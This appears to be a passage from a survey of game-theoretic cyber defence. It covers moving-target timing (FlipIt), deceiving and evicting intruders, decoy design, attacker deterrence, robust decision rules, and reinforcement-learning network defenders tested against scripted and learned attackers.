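In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals from a random starting time, and neither learns when the other moves. If the defender makes α moves a month, they are 1/α months apart. A break-in comes at a random point in this interval, so on average the attacker has control for half of it, or 1/(2α), before the defender takes it back. If a break-in costs k, attacking loses money when

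1/(2α) < k, which means α > 1/(2k).

With k = 0.2, the threshold is 2.5 moves a month. At that rate the defender resets the system every 12 days, and each break-in gives the attacker an average of six days of control, which equals the cost of the break-in. If the defender resets any faster, the attacker does better to give up. Attacking more often doesn't help, because more of the attacker's moves come when it already has control.

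If each reset costs the defender 0.05, resetting at this speed, slightly more than 2.5 times a month, costs about 0.125. With the attacker gone, the defender's benefit is about 0.875.

This result holds only if the attacker knows how often the defender moves. When the players choose their rates without seeing each other's, the formulas of van Dijk and colleagues give an equilibrium in which the defender moves every 12 days and the attacker every 48. The attacker's net benefit is then zero and the defender's is 0.75. If the attacker stayed away, the defender would be tempted to slow down, which would bring the attacker back. A defender who can credibly announce its rate avoids this problem, which is the advantage of commitment in a Stackelberg game. Against an attacker who knows the rate but not the exact times, the defender does best to drive it out unless a defensive move costs more than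 about 1.9 times as much as a break-in.

### An attacker who learns the schedule

Attackers can often find out when the defender last acted. Van Dijk and colleagues give the example of a stolen password, which an attacker can keep trying until it stops working. They model this with an attacker who learns, each time it moves, exactly when the defender last moved.

Resetting at regular intervals is a poor defence against this attacker. Once the attacker knows the interval and the time of one reset, it can predict all the others. It breaks in straight after each reset and has control for almost the whole interval, 1/α, instead of half of it. It will continue as long as 1/α is greater than k, so the defender has to move more than 1/k times a month to drive it out. With k = 0.2, the threshold is five moves a month, twice the earlier rate.

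A defender who moves at a rate between the two thresholds takes a serious risk. At four moves a month, an attacker who doesn't know the timing gives up, because a break-in costs the equivalent of six days of control and yields an average of only 3.75. An attacker who does know the timing gets 7.5 days per break-in and controls the system almost all the time, so the defender gets almost no benefit from paying for four resets a month.

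An attacker who doesn't know the interval in advance can learn it by making enough early attempts. In *QFlip* (2019), Oakley and Oprea gave one player a standard learning algorithm and no information about its opponent's strategy. When the opponent moved at regular intervals, the algorithm learned to move immediately after each of the opponent's moves.

### Why random timing helps

If a defender draws the gaps between its moves at random from an exponential distribution, the chance that it moves in the next hour is the same however long ago it last moved. Knowing the time of the last move therefore doesn't help the attacker. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best response is then to attack at regular intervals or give up, just as if it knew only the defender's average rate of moves.

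The table applies their formulas to a defender who moves four times a month on average, when a break-in costs 0.2.

| Defender's timing | Defender's share of control if the attacker knows only the rate | Defender's share of control if the attacker also learns the last move |
|---|---|---|
| Regular intervals | 100% (the attacker gives up) | Almost 0% |
| Exponential | 68% | 68% |

Exponential timing is worse against the less informed attacker but has a far better worst case.

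It does not make the attacker easier to drive out, since the threshold is still five moves a month. Random gaps vary in length, so a break-in is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. The attacker therefore has control for a full 1/α on average after a break-in, provided it makes no further move first.

A defender that moves too slowly loses less with random timing than with regular timing. For example, a defender might move slightly more than five times a month because it thinks a break-in costs the attacker 0.2, when the true cost is 0.15. It would need to move about 6.7 times a month to make the attacker give up, so the attacker stays. The defender then loses control almost completely with regular timing, but keeps it about 65 per cent of the time with exponential timing.

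In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, combining the two methods worked better than exponential timing alone. After each move, the defender waits for a fixed period and then a random one. When a break-in costs four times as much as a reset, as in this example, their best version is equivalent to waiting seven days and then a random time that averages just over three. The defender moves only about 2.8 times a month, but this drives out even the attacker who learns the last move. The defender's benefit is 0.86, compared with 0.75 for the best exponential timing.

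The fixed wait makes the gaps more even, so the attacker is less likely to land in a very long one. The random wait still hides the exact time of the next reset. An attacker may know that a quiet week follows every reset, but to take full advantage of this it must discover the reset promptly, and that requires another move, which is deducted from its payoff. The doubled rate is therefore necessary with regular or exponential timing, but not with every kind of random timing.

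Kouam and Rass also use random timing in their model of an intruder moving through a network. Their defender knows little about where the intruder is, inspects at random intervals and immediately secures anything it finds compromised.

FlipIt has no decoys, but it suggests how decoys could help against repeated attempts. If they doubled the cost of a successful break-in from 0.2 to 0.4, both thresholds for regular timing would halve, to 1.25 and 2.5 moves a month, so the defender could drive the attacker out with half as many resets.

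This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that every defensive move removes the attacker completely, while a real reset may miss a hidden backdoor. The second is that the attacker wants control for as much of the time as possible, an aim that van Dijk and colleagues distinguish from a one-time mission. An intruder who needs only an hour to copy a customer database may be finished days before the next reset.

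### When eviction makes things worse

Karel Horák and co-workers argue that evicting the attacker, as the defender in FlipIt always wants to do, can be a mistake. An evicted attacker can start again, now undetected and with better knowledge of the network. The defender may do better to leave the attacker in place and feed it false data.

Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2018), in *The Partially Observable Games We Play for Cyber Deception*, describe a version of this game. The network has several layers, starting with outward-facing systems such as email, followed by databases and finally by physical equipment such as sensors and actuators. The attacker starts outside and has four options:

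- It can compromise a machine in the next layer.
- It can wait.
- It can steal a small amount of data without attracting attention.
- It can attack openly, which reveals its presence and forces it to start again from outside.

The defender cannot act until it detects the attacker. It then repeatedly chooses whether to block the attacker or engage it, which means letting it continue under deception. The attacker knows which layer it has reached but not whether the defender has detected it.

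Game theorists call this a one-sided partially observable game because one player sees the full state and the other sees only part of it. Here the defender sees the full state whenever it has a choice to make. It can therefore work out what the attacker should believe, which avoids an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs.

The defender's choice also affects what other intruders can infer from still being inside. Suppose the defender detects 60 out of 100 intruders. If it evicts all 60, the remaining 40 can be sure that it has not found them and that the data they steal is genuine. If it evicts only 30 and feeds false data to the other 30, it is deceiving 30 of the 70 that remain. An intruder who knows the policy should then see about a 43 per cent chance that it is being deceived. Deceiving some intruders therefore protects data even from those the defender has missed, because they can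 no longer be sure that what they steal is real. But an intruder that becomes too suspicious may attack openly while it still can.

How likely an intruder is to return also matters. In an invented example, an intruder who returns does 10 units of damage before the defender detects it again, and it returns after each eviction with probability r. The expected future damage from always evicting it is

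10r / (1 − r).

Keeping the intruder busy with false data costs 12, including the risk that it reaches something real. Eviction costs 2.5 if r is 0.2 and 40 if r is 0.8, and it is the cheaper policy when r is below about 0.55. Eviction becomes less attractive if the intruder learns something useful on each visit. However, a small security team might find engagement far more expensive than 12, because engagement requires the isolated infrastructure and skilled staff that led CISA to treat elicitation as a later step.

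Horák's *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability* mostly studies the opposite case, in which the attacker has full information and the defender doesn't. If the game is zero-sum, a defender who prepares for a perfectly informed attacker has a guarantee that also holds against an attacker who knows less. The defender in the deception game has no such guarantee, because its strategy relies on the attacker's uncertainty. An intruder who can read the security team's email may learn that it has been detected, and the defender could then lose more than the model predicts.

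The game is also hard to solve. Ahmadi and colleagues limit how much the attacker can remember, compute several strong attacks within that limit, and look for a defence that works against all of them. An attacker who can remember more than the limit allows might find a better attack, and one who stays for many months has more to remember.

### When neither side knows whom it faces

Horák and co-workers focus on what to do after detection, but detection can take months. In *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats*, Huang and Zhu (2019) cite a report that US companies in 2018 took an average of 197 days to detect a data breach and 69 days to contain it. An advanced persistent threat is a well-resourced attacker that pursues a specific target and can stay hidden for a long time.

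In their game, the defender doesn't know whether a user is legitimate or an attacker, and the user doesn't know whether the defender is sophisticated, with a good chance of detecting attacks, or primitive. The game has several stages, and after each one both players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as in a signalling game, but the players also have to plan for later stages.

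An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to behave more like a legitimate user, which limits what it can do but makes it harder to identify. Suppose intruders control 1 per cent of a network's accounts, and the defender's software raises an alert on 30 per cent of an intruder's days and 10 per cent of an employee's. After alerts on five days in a row, there is a 71 per cent chance that the user is an intruder. If intruders are cautious enough to cause alerts on only 15 per cent of days, the chance after the same five alerts is just 7 per cent.

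Huang and Zhu applied their model to the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test case. The attacker enters through phishing emails, gains higher access rights and finally tampers with sensor readings to make the plant less efficient. Huang and Zhu found that defending only at the final stage is usually too late, because a well-prepared attacker is ready to strike by then. A defender who learns from the user's behaviour in earlier stages forces a hidden attacker to act more cautiously, which reduces the damage.

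A primitive defender can also deceive the attacker by posing as a sophisticated one, which leaves the attacker with more to learn and lowers its chance of success. But precautions against a possible attacker can hinder legitimate users, so the defender has to balance security against convenience.

The finding about the final stage gives defenders a reason to be cautious about engaging an intruder. Feeding false data to an intruder in the email system may be worthwhile, but if the intruder is close to the plant's controls, one mistake could cause physical damage.

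### An advantage that shrinks over time

In *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, Yang and Zhu ask how long a deception stays useful. Financial arbitrage is profiting from a difference in an asset's price between two markets. They use "cognitive arbitrage" to mean exploiting a gap in knowledge or reasoning, such as the one between what the defender knows about the deception and what the attacker believes about it.

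The period in which this gap is large enough to exploit is a "window of superiority". The window can be defined by a limit on the probability the attacker assigns to the deception actually in use. If the limit is 50 per cent and the probability rises from 20 to 35, 45 and then 60 per cent, the window lasts three steps. The defender can then try to open a new window by switching to another deception. Yang and Zhu assume that each deception works only once and that the defender can switch only a limited number of times.

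The scoring in their example helps explain why the defender does worse the longer the attacker stays. At the end, the defender receives 100 if the attacker is still at the first of five positions and loses 100 if the attacker has reached the critical asset. A longer attack gives the attacker more chances to reach the asset.

Switching makes up for some of this loss. In 10-step attacks that began with no deception, the best single switch was to the more sophisticated deception at step 1 or 2, and a switch at step 3 did worse. With two switches, choosing the best times worked better than spacing them evenly, and the defender came out ahead in all the simulated attacks. Yang and Zhu also suggest improving intrusion detection to shorten the attacker's stay. *When to Deceive* (2025) treats the same problem as a Stackelberg game in which the defender plans the timing of its deceptions over the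 attacker's whole stay.

The exact results depend on payoffs that Yang and Zhu chose for illustration. Their model also fixes the length of the attack in advance, which favours a patient attacker because staying longer never increases the risk of being caught and removed. In the earlier example with ten administrator credentials, an intruder who couldn't recognise the two planted ones became more likely to set off an alarm with every attempt. A longer attack therefore helps the attacker when a decoy serves as a diversion, because the attacker gradually learns the truth, but it helps the defender when the decoy serves as an alarm and the attacker can't recognise it.

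### When an attacker gives up

An attacker who is neither caught nor shut out still has to decide whether to continue. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, propose that an attack remains attractive as long as

p × q × V > C.

Here p is the attacker's perceived chance of reaching the asset, and q, between 0 and 1, is how authentic and useful the attacker expects the asset to be. V is the asset's value to the attacker, and C is the cost of the operation.

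Deception can affect three of these quantities. Decoys waste the attacker's time, which raises C. They also make the route to the real asset uncertain, which lowers p, and make the attacker doubt what it finds, which lowers q. Deception has much less effect on V, the asset's value to the attacker, which can be very different from its value to the owner. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues give the example of a patent that cost its owner a million dollars but is worth far more to a competitor who already has the factories and customers to exploit it.

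Two hypothetical attackers show why V matters so much. Each thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the data and faces a cost of 300.

| | Opportunist | Determined attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the data to the attacker | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected gain if q is 0.8 | 400 | 400,000 |
| Expected gain if decoys lower q to 0.4 | 200 | 200,000 |
| Decision after the decoys | Gives up | Continues |

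The defender would have to raise the cost from 300 to more than 400,000 to deter the determined attacker through cost alone. If the defender relied only on doubt, it would have to lower q below 0.0006 by convincing the attacker that the data is almost certainly worthless.

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues conclude that modest costs or doubts may be enough to deter opportunists and automated mass attacks. An attacker on a mission may put an effectively unlimited value on its target, in which case the defender can only delay the attacker or learn from it. Delay may still help if the defender uses the time to repair a weakness or move the data.

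To deter attackers, a defender should use decoys that make them doubt that anything they find is real. Studying attackers or wasting their resources requires different decoys, which make them believe that the next file may be worth having. Announcing that the network is full of decoys may therefore help to deter opportunists but make it harder to study the attackers who remain.

The condition leaves out some reasons for stopping. It compares attacking with doing nothing, but an opportunist can usually attack someone else, and may leave for a target that looks easier even when the expected gain from this one is positive. An attacker can also run out of money or time while still wanting the data.

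The condition is also easy to misapply once an attack is under way, because a rational attacker ignores what it has already spent and considers only the remaining cost. As the attacker gets closer to the asset, p rises and the remaining cost falls, so it becomes harder to deter. Costs that would have deterred it at the start may have no effect near the end, which is another reason to deceive attackers early.

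### The Deception Exchange Rate

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues also propose a way to measure whether deception costs attackers more than it costs the defender. Their Deception Exchange Rate (DER) is

DER = weighted effort by attackers / total cost to the defender.

The weights reflect how much each attacker matters to the defender. An attacker's effort combines its time in the decoy, the number of commands it issues and return visits it makes, and the complexity of the tools it uploads. The defender's cost includes shared infrastructure, storage for each attacker's session, AI, staff time and risk. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues put these quantities on a common scale, which means choosing how to compare, say, an hour of an attacker's time with a gigabyte of storage. They therefore recommend the DER only for comparing designs under the same assumptions.

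A high DER may not mean that deception is making attackers give up. Return visits increase the score, so a decoy that an intruder visits every week can score higher than one that makes the intruder leave for good. Time in the decoy can also be misleading, because an automated attacker may wait for hours using almost no resources. The DER is therefore more useful to defenders who want to occupy or study attackers than to those who want to deter them.

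Many honeypots reset after each session, so a returning attacker finds their files and backdoor gone and may realise that the machine is fake. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues propose keeping a separate false environment for each attacker. The system would try to recognise a returning attacker from clues such as a reused backdoor, password or network address, then restore the environment that attacker left. If the clues were inconclusive, it would show only details consistent with all the likely candidates until it had more evidence.

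Their prototype does not yet do this. It combines Cowrie, an established honeypot program, with a language model that answers the commands Cowrie can't handle. One model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, gave plausible answers to about 97 per cent of commands in a benchmark but only about 57 per cent in the working honeypot, partly because it sometimes printed its own reasoning, from which an intruder would immediately know that the machine was not real. After Cantelli-Forti and colleagues added filters and other fixes, it passed their automatic checks on about 100 per cent of a set of 13 commands, but no attacker tried to expose the honeypot.

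Cantelli-Forti and colleagues reduced the text their honeypot's language model processed from about 13,100 tokens (small pieces of text) per session to 4,900, a saving of 63 per cent, by answering more commands without the model and shortening its instructions. If the model accounted for a fifth of the defender's total cost, and its cost fell in the same proportion, the DER would rise by about 14 per cent, assuming attackers' effort stayed the same. They did not measure attackers' costs, so the experiment provides no evidence that the honeypot makes attackers spend more or give up sooner.

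## Choosing a defence when the attacker is unknown

A defender rarely knows how persistent its next attacker will be, or how good at recognising decoys. An invented example shows how much both can matter. In a large network, 40 per cent of the machines are decoys, and each real machine the attacker touches has a 10 per cent chance of holding the asset it wants. The attacker tries machines at random. If it recognises a decoy, it skips that machine without penalty and without using up an attempt.

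The defender can choose between static and reactive decoys. A static decoy only wastes the attempt of an attacker who touches it, while a reactive decoy also permanently evicts the attacker on first contact. The table gives the attacker's chance of finding the asset.

| Attacker type | Static decoys | Decoys that evict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 attempts, recognises no decoys | 27% | 12% |
| 50 attempts, recognises no decoys | 95% | 13% |
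| 5 attempts, recognises 90% of decoys | 39% | 34% |
| 50 attempts, recognises 90% of decoys | 99% | 60% |

Suppose the attacker recognises a share r of the decoys. Out of every 100 machines it comes across, it touches the 60 real ones and 40(1 − r) decoys. The chance that an attempt lands on a decoy is therefore

c = 40(1 − r) / (60 + 40(1 − r)),

and the chance that it finds the asset is s = 0.1(1 − c). Without recognition, c is 40 per cent and s is 6 per cent. With 90 per cent recognition, the attacker touches only 4 decoys for every 60 real machines, so c falls to 6.25 per cent and s rises to about 9.4 per cent.

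Against static decoys, the attacker fails only if all n attempts fail, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

With eviction, the attacker gets another attempt only if the last one neither found the asset nor hit a decoy, which has probability 1 − s − c. Adding up the chances of success on each attempt gives

[s / (s + c)] × [1 − (1 − s − c)^n].

Under the static formula, the attacker's chance of success approaches 1 as n grows, so a persistent attacker eventually succeeds even if it never recognises a decoy. Under the eviction formula, however persistent the attacker is, its chance of success never exceeds s / (s + c), the chance of finding the asset before touching a decoy. This limit rises with the attacker's ability to recognise decoys, from 13 per cent if it recognises none to 60 per cent if it recognises 90 per cent of them and 100 per cent if it recognises them all.

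The cap also depends on eviction being permanent. An attacker who recognises no decoys has a 13 per cent chance of finding the asset on each visit. If the attacker can return nine times after being evicted, the chance of finding it over all ten visits is about 75 per cent.

### Three rules for choosing

Eviction does better than static decoys against all four attacker types, so a defender would always choose it if it had no drawbacks. But someone has to respond to the alarms, and an employee who strays into a decoy may lose access for a day. Suppose the asset is worth 100 to the defender and using eviction adds 40 to the defender's loss, whichever attacker turns up. The table gives the defender's average loss and its regret, which is the extra loss compared with the better policy for that type.

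| Attacker type | Loss, static | Loss, eviction | Regret, static | Regret, eviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 attempts, no recognition | 27 | 52 | 0 | 25 |
| 50 attempts, no recognition | 95 | 53 | 42 | 0 |
| 5 attempts, 90% recognition | 39 | 74 | 0 | 35 |
| 50 attempts, 90% recognition | 99 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

A Bayesian defender gives each attacker type a probability and picks the policy with the lowest expected loss. If it expects no attacker to recognise any decoys, it should choose eviction only when it thinks more than 37 per cent of attackers are persistent, because below that share eviction adds more loss than it prevents.

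A minimax defender compares only the worst number in each column, so it picks static decoys, whose worst number is 99, compared with 100 for the other policy. That choice depends on an attacker type against whom neither policy works well. The defender gives up an improvement of 42 against persistent attackers who recognise nothing to gain an improvement of 1 against that type.

Minimax regret avoids this by choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is eviction, with a largest regret of 35 compared with 42. A defender who is willing to randomise can limit its expected regret to about 19 by choosing eviction with probability 0.55. Both cautious rules would choose eviction if it cost 20 instead of 40.

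All three rules need a list of attacker types and an estimate of each policy's loss against each type. The Bayesian rule also needs probabilities, which are often the hardest part to justify. Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but its answer depends on which other policies the defender considers. For example, a third policy might lose 20 against the brief attacker with good recognition and 100 against every other type. This policy is poor, with a regret of up to 73, but including it raises the largest regret of eviction from 35 to 54. The rule then switches from eviction to static decoys, although the losses for both are unchanged.

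No rule protects against an attacker type missing from the list. A defender who evicts loses about 115 against an attacker who can return nine times, a larger loss than any in the table. A policy is robust only over a stated range of attacker types, and that range has to include the kinds of persistence the defender may meet.

### When the attacker's preferences are unknown

The attacker types in the table all want the same asset. Real attackers may want different things, and their preferences need not be the reverse of the defender's. A criminal might look for whatever sells, while the defender worries most about national security. Schlenker and colleagues' masking game leaves this out because it is zero-sum. *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games under Partial Attacker Valuation Information* (Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues, 2019) gives the two players separate valuations.

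Their example has six machines in four configurations. In the last column but one, a higher number means a smaller loss for the defender.

| Configuration | Machines | Value to the attacker | Defender's payoff if attacked | Affordable looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | Look 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Look 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 | Look 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 11 | Look 2 or look 3 |

The attacker most wants the machine with configuration 4, which is also the one the defender minds losing least. The defender only has to decide whether to mask it with look 2 or look 3. Masking it with look 2 raises that look's average value to the attacker to 5, so the attacker prefers look 1 and gains 7, and the defender gets 8. Masking it with look 3 raises that look's average to 8, so the attacker chooses look 3 and the defender gets 9. Both players do better with look 3, but a defender who assumed a zero-sum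 game would try to limit the attacker's gain, choose look 2, and get one point less.

Thakoor and colleagues also assume that the attacker breaks ties against the defender, who can't tip the balance with a fixed arrangement of masks.

They suggest minimax regret for a defender who is unsure of the attacker's valuations, but they don't work it out. To extend their example, suppose the defender doesn't know whether the attacker values configuration 2 at 2, 6 or 9.

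| Attacker's value for configuration 2 | Defender's payoff, machine 4 behind look 2 | Defender's payoff, machine 4 behind look 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 |

Under minimax, the defender chooses look 2, which never gives less than 5. Under minimax regret, the defender chooses look 3, which misses out on at most 3, compared with 4 for look 2. A Bayesian defender who thinks the three values equally likely also chooses look 3, for an average of 6.7 instead of 6. Even a defender who knows very little about the attacker can see that the choice depends on how likely the attacker is to badly want the machines whose loss would do the most harm.

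### Attackers who dislike risk

Even an attacker with known preferences may not be fully rational in pursuing them. *Exploiting Bounded Rationality in Risk-based Cyber Camouflage Games* (Thakoor, Jabbari and colleagues, 2020) studies risk-averse attackers. In its game, the attacker chooses which machine appearance to target and which exploit to use, and gains nothing if the machine's true configuration is not the one the exploit was written for.

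For example, suppose five machines look identical to an attacker. Four have a configuration worth 2 and one has a configuration worth 10. The exploit for the common configuration gains 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and the exploit for the rare one gains 0.2 × 10 = 2. A rational attacker uses the exploit for the rare configuration, though it will fail four times out of five. Many people would choose the safer exploit for the common configuration.

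Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between risky options, can describe this preference. In the version Thakoor and colleagues use, an attacker treats a value v as if it were

c(v/c)^λ,

where c is the largest value in the network. A λ of 1 means no distortion, and a lower λ means a stronger dislike of risk. If λ is 0.5 in the example, the value of 2 feels like 4.5 while the value of 10 still feels like 10. The safe exploit then scores 3.6 and the risky one 2. Any attacker with λ below about 0.86 plays safe. Prospect theory also says that people misjudge probabilities, but including that would have made the best masks too hard to compute.

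The defender can use this knowledge in three ways, which differ in how much they assume about the attacker.

The most demanding option is to estimate λ from records of past attacks. The defender chooses the λ that makes the recorded choices most probable, allowing for some randomness in them, and then finds the best masks against an attacker with that λ. It has to use a single value for all attackers because it can't measure an intruder's attitude to risk before the attack.

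Thakoor and colleagues tested this on random networks of 15 machines, with simulated attackers whose λ varied. The table shows how the defender's average loss changed compared with planning for a rational attacker.

| Population of attackers | Average λ of 0.29 | Average λ of 0.50 | Average λ of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar | −20% | −14% | −12% |
| Moderately varied | −17% | −6% | −6% |
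| Highly varied | −12% | −3% | +7% |

The fitted model helps most when attackers are alike and strongly risk-averse. When they vary widely and are only mildly risk-averse, the defender does better to assume they are rational. These tests also favour the fitted model, since the attackers distort values by the same formula the defender fits. Against attackers who distorted values differently, the fitted masks lost much more than masks designed for rational attackers did.

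Another method needs no formula and no records. It assumes only that a machine's appeal to attackers rises with its value, and that each extra unit of value adds no more appeal than the last. Infinitely many distortions satisfy these conditions, and the defender picks the masks with the smallest worst-case regret over all of them. Because the algorithm cannot check every distortion, it starts with a few. It finds the best masks for those, searches for the distortion that would make the defender regret them most, adds it to the list and repeats until no new distortion increases the worst-case regret. In four test populations, this method reduced worst-case regret by up to 40 per cent compared with planning for rational attackers, and by up to 30 per cent compared with the fitted model.

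The last method, called GEBRA, makes no assumption about how attackers err. It applies to games in which an attacker's mistakes generally help the defender, and it looks for masks that make those mistakes help more. Suppose the attacker's best option is worth α to it and costs the defender γ. For every other option, with attacker gain U_A and defender loss L, GEBRA requires

γ − L ≥ β(α − U_A).

If β is 0.5 and the attacker chooses an option worth 2 less than its best, the defender's loss must be at least 1 smaller. In a zero-sum game the two differences are always equal, so the condition always holds for any β up to 1. It matters only when the players value the machines differently.

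GEBRA reduced the defender's average loss by about 10 per cent against attackers who chose almost at random, but increased it by about 10 per cent against nearly rational ones. The defender benefits more from the attacker's mistakes in exchange for doing worse when the attacker makes none. So even a defender who uses a method with no model of the attacker is assuming that the attacker will make mistakes often enough to justify that trade-off.

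### Attackers who pretend to be another type

A defender who fits a model to past attacks assumes that the attackers chose what they preferred. An attacker who knows the defender is learning has a reason to choose something else.

In *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, Nguyen and Xu (2019) study an attacker that consistently behaves as if it had different payoffs. The defender learns these false payoffs and commits to the best strategy against them. The paper's example has three targets and one guard.

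| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, guard present | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Attacker, no guard | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Defender, guard present | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Defender, no guard | −3 | −2 | 0 |

If the attacker is honest, the defender guards each target a third of the time. The attacker then expects to gain 1/3 from any target. Under the usual rule for ties, it attacks target 3, which also gives the defender 1/3.

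Now suppose the attacker behaves almost as if it only wanted to hurt the defender. An attack on target 3 hurts the defender least, so the defender stops guarding it and covers target 1 two thirds of the time and target 2 one third. The attacker attacks target 3 and gains 1, and the defender gets 0.

The attacker would gain 2 from target 1 if it were unguarded, but it cannot bring that about by pretending, because a defender who expected an attack on target 1 would move some of its guard there.

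Nguyen and Xu prove that this pattern holds generally in security games. If the attacker can imitate any payoffs, its best pretence always leads the defender to play the defender's minimax strategy, whatever the attacker's true payoffs are. In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains nothing by pretending.

The result limits what the defender can lose by learning. Against an unrestricted imitator, a defender who learns does no better or worse than one who ignores the data and plays minimax from the start, and the attacker chooses the same target in both cases. If the attacker can lie only a little, or only about some targets, the defender keeps part of what it would have gained from honest data.

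This model leaves out the losses that pretending usually brings, though. To pass for another type, an attacker has to make attacks it would otherwise not choose. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) includes these losses. In its game, the attacker strikes two or three times, and the defender updates its beliefs about the attacker's type by Bayes' rule after each attack. The attacker lies when it attacks a target that isn't its best immediate choice.

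In their simulations, attackers lied most when the defender was unsure of their type, because one odd attack won't change the mind of a defender that is already nearly certain. Attackers also lied more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had enough resources to cover nearly all of them. They lied more at the first step of a three-step game than in a two-step game, because they had longer to profit from the false impression. A persistent attacker therefore has more reason to mislead than a brief one.

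A defender who took every attack at face value lost a lot to these attackers. One who expected some lying avoided most of that loss. The policies from the start of this section show why. Suppose the defender considers only attackers who recognise no decoys, and thinks half are brief and half persistent. One of them leaves after a few attempts. If persistent attackers never pretend, the visitor must be a brief one, and the defender can save the cost of eviction. If they pretend with probability m, the chance that this visitor is persistent is

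m / (1 + m).

Eviction is worthwhile above 37 per cent, so a defender who allows for pretence can still relax if m is below about 0.6. At higher values of m, an early departure is too weak as evidence to justify relaxing. A defender who assumes m is zero will relax every time, and a persistent attacker who comes back will then find the asset 95 per cent of the time instead of 13 per cent.

### Policies learned in simulation

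Real networks are too large for tables like these, so many researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a defence by trial and error in a simulated network. The program receives rewards or penalties for its actions and gradually favours those that earn higher rewards. The attackers in the simulator then take the place of the list of types, whether or not researchers chose them for that purpose.

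A common test is the second CAGE Challenge, a contest with two scripted attackers. B-line heads straight for the most important server, as if it already knew the network, while Meander works through the network one part at a time. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) reports how defenders trained against one attacker performed against the other. Scores closer to zero are better. The defender trained on Meander scored −15.9 against B-line, and the one trained on B-line scored −20.8 against Meander. The second defender's scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 14.5 compared with 5.2.

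Training against both attackers seems to do little harm to a defence. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a defender trained only on Meander did slightly worse against Meander than one trained on both. In theory a specialist should do at least as well against its own opponent, so the general defender probably learned something useful from B-line that the specialist missed. *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025) describes a similar result. A defender trained on a variety of other attacks, including data theft and ransomware, handled a flood of traffic from a single attacker better than a defender trained only on that kind of flood.

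Scripted attackers are still an easy test because they don't look for the defender's weaknesses. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) trained attackers against existing defenders, including entries from the CAGE contest, and gave the attackers new actions such as stealthier moves and denial of service. All the learned attackers reduced the defenders' rewards significantly more than the scripted attackers B-line and Meander did. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports that every defender it tested did significantly worse when an unfamiliar learned attacker replaced the scripted ones. The scripted attackers used the available routes about equally, while the learned one preferred routes through software vulnerabilities. On average, the learned attacker reached more of its goals than any other attacker. The defenders completely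 stopped one scripted attacker, which searches the network in a fixed order.

A high score against scripted attackers is therefore poor evidence of how a policy will do against an intelligent one. But this doesn't mean a defender should train only against the strongest attacker available. Galinkin et al. trained two defenders against ransomware attackers in a simulated network of 50 machines. One trained against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw, and the other against an attacker that could see only the machines it controlled and their neighbours, but not how vulnerable they were.

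The defender trained against the better-informed attacker did worse on average. It spent 42 per cent of its actions on restoring machines, the most expensive option, compared with 33 per cent for the other defender, which did more to secure machines in advance. Galinkin et al. call this the "price of pessimism". Some of the shortfall, however, comes from the learning method. Because the pessimistic defender could rarely beat its opponent, it learned to limit its losses instead of finding ways to win, and longer training made its results worse. An exact minimax policy would avoid this problem but would still miss some chances against weaker attackers. Both defenders did well against a scripted attacker that neither had faced in training, which suggests that training against opponents that learn is effective.

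### Widening the range of attackers

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) adds new attackers as training goes on, so the people who build the simulator don't have to think of every attacker in advance. Training starts with a few policies for each side and finds an equilibrium between them. Each side then learns a better response to the other's equilibrium strategy and adds it to its list of policies, and the process repeats. A defence that relies on one attacker's habits won't last long, because a later attacker will learn to exploit it.

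They applied the method to a simulated network based on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that has compromised critical infrastructure in the United States. The attacker may also hold a "zero-day", an exploit that the defender doesn't know about. Both players know how likely each possible exploit is, but only the attacker knows which one it has. This is the Bayesian rule again, with exploits in place of attacker types. The resulting strategies tended to do better than simple rules of thumb. But the learning step finds a better response, not necessarily the best one, so the process may have missed a stronger attacker.

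A defender can also try to work out the attacker's type during the attack. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender to do this in an emulated network of eight machines. Their "avoidant" attacker leaves a machine at the first suspicious sign, while their "enticed" attacker carries on if the prize looks good enough. The defender can isolate or restart a machine, watch it more closely, plant decoys or do nothing. It sees alerts, many of them triggered by ordinary users, but never the attacker's type. The table gives its average loss over an attack of about eight minutes.

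| Defender | Against the avoidant attacker | Against the enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48 | 38 |
| Without separating out ordinary users' activity | 62 | 48 |
| Also without predicting the attacker's behaviour | 78 | 58 |
| Fixed rules based on expert practice | 138 | 88 |
| Random actions | 152 | 242 |
| No action | 178 | 285 |

The fixed rules place a honeypot and a decoy file, then isolate any machine where an intruder touches a decoy or an alert suggests someone has gained higher access rights. They work well against the enticed attacker but are hardly better than random actions against the avoidant one, which probably spots many decoys before triggering them. Testing the rules only against the enticed attacker would therefore greatly overstate how well they work.

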